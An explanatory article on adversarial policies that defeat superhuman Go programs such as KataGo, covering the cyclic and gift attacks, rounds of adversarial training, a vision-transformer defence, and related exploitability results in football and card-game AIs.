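He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a KataGo version run by someone outside the team. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that head start would expect to beat any opponent. KataGo and Leela Zero lost to him even when they searched with 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack on ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

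A human who understood the strategy beat Leela Zero, although the adversary itself had won only 6% of its games against it. The adversary's low win rate was therefore a poor guide to whether Leela Zero shared the weakness. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy, although an expert played the demonstration games in the paper.

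### Three objections

Some Go players objected to the scoring rule used in the passing attack. When people finish a game, they agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. By that custom, KataGo had won. Wang and colleagues answer that they switched off KataGo's settings for human-style play and that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. The network also receives the rules as an input. Wu estimated that closely related rules made up between a few per cent and 20% of its training data.

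I think the reply is right on the narrow question, because exploitability is defined for one program under one set of rules, and under these rules KataGo lost games from winning positions. But this attack reveals little about how well KataGo understands Go as people play it. The objection doesn't apply to the cyclic attack, in which the adversary captures the stones on the board.

Another objection is that loops like these hardly ever arise in normal play, which is true and explains how the weakness survived. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for analysis, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the flaw before they did. Self-play tends to remove only the weaknesses that are easy to find by chance.

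The rarity of loops in normal play does not protect KataGo, because the adversary produces them on purpose. In each of ten KataGo defeats that the expert examined, the board contained a loop or a loop missing a single stone. If a looped group in danger comes up in one ordinary game in 10,000, an opponent who creates one in every game makes it 10,000 times as common, which is a coverage ratio of 10,000. Unlike the altered boards that Lan and colleagues built, these positions arise from legal moves by both sides, with KataGo choosing its own.

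The last objection is that beating KataGo means little if the adversary can't beat a beginner. A team member who was new to Go defeated both adversaries. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games against the public on KGS and was ranked around 17 kyu, which is novice level. It may have played a little below its best there, because it predicted its human opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo.

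The adversary's win over KataGo is informative because the adversary is otherwise weak at Go. If a stronger player had beaten KataGo, we would have learned only that a stronger player exists, and Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack. They wanted an opponent that beats KataGo but loses to players KataGo beats, because such an opponent must be exploiting a specific flaw in KataGo.

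### Six hundred points above KataGo

The Elo model can't describe this result. By its formula, a player who wins 97% of games against KataGo must be rated

$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.97}{0.03}\approx 604$$

points higher. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is rated about 4,500 with a search of only 512 playouts per move, on a scale where the best human had 3,845. The adversary's rating would then be at least 5,100, and the best human should beat it less than once in 1,300 games.

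The adversary's games against people imply a much lower rating. GNU Go, an old program that ranks between 10 and 11 kyu on KGS, is stronger than a 17 kyu player. The paper also estimates that the champion Lee Sedol is about 2,070 points above GNU Go. The games against people therefore place the adversary over 2,000 points below a champion, while the other results place it over 1,200 points above the best human.

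The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats novices, and novices beat the adversary, so no single rating for the adversary could correctly predict the winner of all three matchups.

Wang and colleagues had some reason to expect fewer cycles at this level. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A usually beats C. KataGo may have been further from perfect play than its results suggested.

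### Does KataGo count as superhuman?

Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman in the title of the paper that describes how to beat it. KataGo had not played a formal match against top professionals, so they support the claim with a chain of comparisons:

- ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. The researchers assume from this that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time.
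- An early KataGo network was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo when both used the same number of visits.
- Test games linked that network to the newer KataGo, first without search and then with it.

By this estimate, the new network plays like a weak professional without search and is stronger than the best humans with around 128 playouts per move.

The chain of comparisons behind KataGo's estimated rating is imprecise. A record of 20 wins in 20 games is compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%. Adding up rating differences also assumes that Go is transitive, and the paper's main result is that it sometimes isn't. Similar calculations for the AlphaZero program that Timbers and colleagues attacked gave ratings from 3,174 to 3,813, depending on which program was used as the reference. Still, KataGo's estimated lead over the best human is more than 600 points at 512 playouts and grows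 with more search, so moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion that it is superhuman against ordinary opponents.

Silver and colleagues used "superhuman" in the same sense, to describe results against the opponents AlphaZero had met. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the KataGo paper, was more critical of the word, telling the *Financial Times* in February 2023 that people had been too hasty to credit machines with superhuman intelligence. Timbers and colleagues treat match results and exploitability as complementary. They suggest that developers could reasonably give more weight to match results if attackers can't get enough access to a program to probe it.

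Much of the disagreement depends on which humans we compare with KataGo. It was far better than any human who played ordinary Go against it, but a human who knew about loops could give it a nine-stone head start and still win. The attack therefore refutes the claim that no human could beat KataGo at these settings.

### Outside board games

Before the work on Go, researchers had trained adversaries mainly against simulated robots, none of them superhuman. Wang and colleagues note that those adversaries could often win by slightly changing the other robot's actions. For an adversary to beat KataGo, KataGo had to choose whole moves that lost the game, and its mistakes were stranger than the robots'.

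MADRID, a method that Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, looks for weaknesses in a football-playing program by changing where the players and the ball start instead of training a new opponent. It keeps a varied collection of the setups in which the program does worst, measured by *regret*, which is how much better another policy would have done from the same setup. The researchers used it on TiZero, a leading program for a simulated eleven-a-side game, and found tactical errors in many parts of the pitch.

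Like a trained opponent's win rate, this regret is a lower bound, because a better comparison policy might reveal a larger one. Because MADRID places the players itself, a high regret shows that TiZero plays a situation badly, but not that an opponent can create that situation. Altered Go boards have the same limitation. Showing that an opponent can create the situation requires further play from the kick-off.

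## Whether search or adversarial training removes the weakness

Researchers have tried to stop the cyclic attack on KataGo by letting the program search further before each move, training it on the positions where it goes wrong, and using a different type of neural network. More search made the attack less reliable, and training made the original adversary almost harmless. But for every defended program they tested, researchers trained a new adversary that won a large share of the games, usually by capturing a loop of stones again.

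### Why search repairs some errors and not others

Suppose one of KataGo's looped groups is in danger. One move saves the group, and another gains five points elsewhere. If KataGo takes the five points, the adversary captures the group seven moves later, counting both players' moves.

A search that looks five moves ahead doesn't reach the capture. It relies on the network's evaluation of positions where the group is still on the board, and the network rates the group as safe in all of them. Saving the group looks like a waste of a turn, so KataGo takes the five points. A search that reaches the capture finds the right move, because the stones are gone and the evaluation no longer depends on whether the network rates them as safe.

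The work of searching multiplies with every extra move of look-ahead, so an adversary can cancel out a large increase in search with a slightly longer trap. The cyclic adversary seems to have learned to do this. Wang and colleagues examined 25 of its wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits per move and 25 at 10 million. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game in the first set, and 8.4 moves after it in the second. The second set came from a later version of the adversary, which had trained against much deeper searches.

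The table shows how often the finished adversary beat KataGo as it was before its developers responded to the attack.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo still lost most of its games to the adversary with about 2,400 times as much search, at 10 million visits instead of 4,096. Only 50 games were played at 10 million visits, so the adversary's true win rate there could be anywhere from roughly 58% to 83%. The adversary loses badly when its attack fails. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes records of two games that the adversary lost at 10 million visits, by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

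Extra search makes KataGo stronger in ordinary games, so its only drawback is the time it takes. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

### What the falling win rate measures

More search could lower the adversary's win rate either because KataGo evaluates loops better or because the adversary, which plans as if KataGo didn't search, predicts KataGo's replies less accurately.

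Poor prediction explains at least some of the fall. The adversary lost nine of the 50 games at 1 million visits. In five of those, it had already trapped a loop and reached a winning position, then made a mistake that let KataGo escape. When Wang and colleagues returned to those five positions and had the adversary use some search to predict KataGo's replies, it found the right move in all five, although the search it needed ranged from 10 visits to 100,000. If it had won those games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%.

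To test KataGo's judgement separately, the researchers took ten games that it had lost at 1,600 visits and gave it more search at the last position where it could still win. It chose a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. More search therefore corrects many of these mistakes.

Those ten traps came from an early version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo, using 1 million visits, had lost to the finished adversary. KataGo chose a losing move in all five even when given a billion visits for each, around a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments.

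### Training on known attacks

*Adversarial training* adds examples of an attack to a program's training data. KataGo's developers first did this in December 2022, when they started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the adversary was carrying out the cyclic attack. David Wu spent hours adding pairs of similar groups with different numbers of liberties so that the network could learn to tell them apart. The share of games started from attack positions later grew to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players found other kinds of loop.

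The original adversary lost all 400 games against KataGo's May 2023 network at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then continued the adversary's training against the newer networks, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The extra training reduced its win rate against the original KataGo from 97.3% to 56%. The most effective attack on the retrained network was still cyclic, but slightly different from the original attack.

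Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested two later networks. Judging by the amount of training data, the December 2023 network had received over three times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network, and the May 2024 network nearly five times as much.

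The researchers trained an adversary against the December 2023 network for several months, periodically switching its opponent to KataGo's latest release. The adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the loop every time, perhaps because KataGo's training had left fewer shapes that worked.

They also trained an adversary from an early version of the original that had not yet learned to capture loops. It found a different flaw, which the researchers call the *gift attack*. KataGo needlessly offers two stones, and the adversary takes them. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. As a result, a dead group of the adversary's stones comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

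The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but far fewer above about 1,000. The disaster comes a small, fixed number of moves after the gift, so a slightly longer search finds it. In the cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. The retrained cyclic adversary won 3% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. The gift adversary won none of 200 games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built larger, longer loops. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 visits.

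This last adversary took 293 days of training on one V100 GPU, less than 1% of the computing used to train the network it beat. But its training started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network, and including that earlier training raises the share to about 9%.

The May 2024 network wasn't necessarily easier to beat than the December 2023 network, although it lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits and the December network lost 27%. The adversary with the larger loops won 35% of its games against the December network at that budget, even though it had trained against the May one. The December network's loss rate was therefore only 27% partly because the adversary it faced had learned a less effective kind of loop.

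Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had copied the original attack, also beat the December 2023 network by copying the new ones. He needed more than 20 attempts to win at 512 visits when he imitated the first of the network's cyclic adversaries. When he imitated the adversary with the larger loops, he won at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

KataGo's adversarial training did not visibly reduce its ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues estimate that, with only 64 visits per move, the December network was rated 3,951 and the May network 3,967, both above the highest rating any human had reached, 3,877. But the developers didn't train a version without the attack positions for comparison, so general improvement from further training could have hidden a small loss of strength.

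### A known attack is a held-out test

The retrained network hasn't seen the exact positions that arise in new games against the old adversary, so these games are a held-out test of whether it has learned to defend against that adversary. The May 2024 network won 97% of its games against one known adversary and all of its games against another.

Results against known adversaries are weak evidence about the worst case, because they set only a lower bound on what a best response would win. Training on those adversaries lowers the bound, but a best response may win as often as before. The old cyclic adversary won 3% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits, which put the lower bound on the network's exploitability at zero. The new adversary won 75% against the same network at the same number of visits, which raised the bound to 0.5.

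The networks seem to have learned to handle particular loops without learning the general principle. Tseng and colleagues point out that the same defence works against all the main cyclic attacks they found, which is to capture the small group inside the loop before the adversary captures the loop. A person who knows how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but the networks had to learn each variation separately.

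The researchers therefore propose a standard called *human robustness*. A program fails it if an observer could find a point in a lost game where a reasonably skilled person, taking over briefly, would reliably have done much better. By this standard, even a 27% win rate against KataGo at 65,536 visits shows a serious flaw, because amateurs can see how to avoid these losses.

They also measure how much computing an attacker needs. Anyone with a copy of a program can win half their games against it with no training, so a win rate near 50% is informative only if the adversary is much weaker than the program in other respects or took much less computing to train.

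### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If training on one attack leaves others open, we could keep finding new attacks and training on those too. Tseng and colleagues tried this for nine rounds, starting from the original KataGo and cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new version of KataGo.

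Too much adversarial training can damage ordinary play. In early experiments, KataGo often became much weaker when ordinary self-play made up 80% or less of its training data. When self-play made up 95% or more, it was slower to learn to resist the adversary. The researchers settled on about 90% self-play.

After nine rounds, the program was still far stronger than any human. At 4,096 visits, it was rated about 107 points below the original, which won 66% of the games between them.

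The defended program lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. The researchers then trained a ninth adversary, which the program had never played. This adversary won 59% of games against the program at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained against the program at no more than 512 visits.

They also trained two adversaries that hadn't taken part in the earlier rounds. One started from an early version of the original adversary and learned to build an elongated loop while leaving many of its own stones open to capture. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The other started from the finished version of the original adversary and won 91% at 512 visits but 5% at 4,096.

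The program would have seemed nearly safe at 4,096 visits if it had been tested against only those two adversaries, but the ninth adversary won most of its games at that setting. The defended programs from rounds five, six and eight also looked robust because the adversaries trained against them did poorly, but the ninth adversary beat all three, even at high search budgets. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on ineffective versions of the attack.

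The compute required limited the number of rounds. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Since a program can learn to resist a known attack with little compute, Tseng and colleagues suggest that a faster way of finding attacks might let developers train against enough of them.

They also suggest training programs against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of themselves, or updating a program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, which would leave the attacker no fixed player to search for weaknesses. They didn't test either idea.

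### Replacing the network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Wu's explanation for KataGo's trouble with loops depends on this design. A *vision transformer* might not have the same problem, because it divides the board into small patches and lets each patch use information from every other patch directly.

Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional layers with a 16-layer transformer and trained it from scratch on its own games. Training took 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits per move and slightly above them with 65,536. A version using 65,536 visits won two of three games against professionals.

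The transformer was worse than a convolutional network in ordinary play. It learned more slowly and needed far more search to reach the same strength. In a separate comparison, a small convolutional network was slightly stronger than an eight-layer transformer with five times as many parameters.

The transformer had the same weakness. The original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. That share is small, but high for a program that loses to amateurs. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack and found it the easiest of the defended programs to beat.

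On an 11×11 board, the researchers set up a position with a loop that Black should win. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the loop, White's chance dropped to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits, the transformer's estimate for the original position was also correct, with White at 6.5%. As with KataGo, enough search can correct the network's mistake if the trap is short.

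The experiment rules out convolution as the only cause of the weakness but doesn't identify the cause. Tseng and colleagues think it could be self-play, since a program that only plays itself may never face an opponent that builds loops on purpose. They also can't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better, though the one they trained lost to the attack even on 13×13 boards, where it has less to process.

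The table compares the defended programs. "Old adversary" means one that existed before or during the program's training, and "new adversary" means one that researchers trained against the finished program.

| Defended program | Ordinary strength | Wins by old adversary | Wins by new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Above the best humans at 64 visits | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
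| KataGo, May 2024 | Above the best humans at 64 visits | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 107 points below the original at 4,096 visits | A few per cent | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | About equal to the best humans at 32,768 visits | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Extra search helped these programs less against the strongest adversaries than in ordinary games. Each program needed a bigger increase in search to beat the adversary than to beat a copy of itself with a fixed search budget.

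These results cover KataGo only up to May 2024. That month, its developers also began releasing networks with a larger design, which Tseng and colleagues didn't test because their software couldn't yet run them. The 75% figure therefore doesn't measure the vulnerability of those networks or any released since.

### Search and exploitability in a card game

Search also made a difference in *Legends of Code and Magic*, a card game that researchers designed for AI competitions. Each player builds a 30-card deck, then plays without seeing the other's hand. ByteRL, which won the 2022 competition, uses a neural network without search. In an earlier study, a trained opponent beat ByteRL in about 90% of games.

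*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) presents a rival program that uses search. The program's network learned to imitate the competition's runner-up. Before each turn, the program considers many plans and samples cards the opponent might hold. It then predicts the opponent's next turn in each case, scores the resulting positions with its network and chooses the plan with the best average score.

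Under the competition's time limit, this program beat ByteRL in 51.35% of 10,000 games. Without search, the same network won only 26.8%. But the search evaluates each sampled hand as if the cards were visible, which in theory can make its play exploitable. Rubin therefore froze each program and used the earlier study's method to train an opponent to beat it.

| Program | Win rate against ByteRL | Trained opponent's win rate | Trained opponent's peak |
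|---|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | About 50% | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search with 16 sampled hands | 50.5% | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search with 64 sampled hands | 56.6% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

ByteRL and the first search program were almost exactly even against each other, but a trained opponent won 90.1% of games against ByteRL and 61.9% against the search program. A second search program did better against ByteRL than the first did, but it lost more often to its trained opponent, in 69.3% of games.

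The last comparison is weakened because the columns use different settings. In the games against ByteRL, both search programs sampled 64 hands but differed in their assumptions about the opponent's deck. In the attacks, both were given the opponent's deck list but differed in how many hands they sampled. (The table's caption gives 64 for both attacks, but the rest of the paper gives 16 and 64.) The more exploited program therefore wasn't the one that scored 56.6%.

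Rubin also trained only one opponent per program. In Go, different training runs against the same network produced adversaries with very different win rates, so a second run could change the order of the two search programs. The gap between them and ByteRL is much larger, at 21 to 28 points, and only an unusually poor pair of training runs would explain it.

Even so, search may not account for the whole gap. The search programs used a different network from ByteRL's, and Rubin didn't train an opponent against that network without search. Rubin also didn't attack the version that won 51.35% of its games under the time limit. That version searches more, and Rubin thinks it is probably easier to exploit.

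Rubin also trained networks with 2.5 million and 10 million parameters on different amounts of recorded play, and compared their *validation loss* (prediction error on data kept out of training) with their win rates. The loss depended on the combination of network size and amount of data. In play, however, quadrupling the data raised the win rate by about eight percentage points for both network sizes, and the larger network had no clear advantage.
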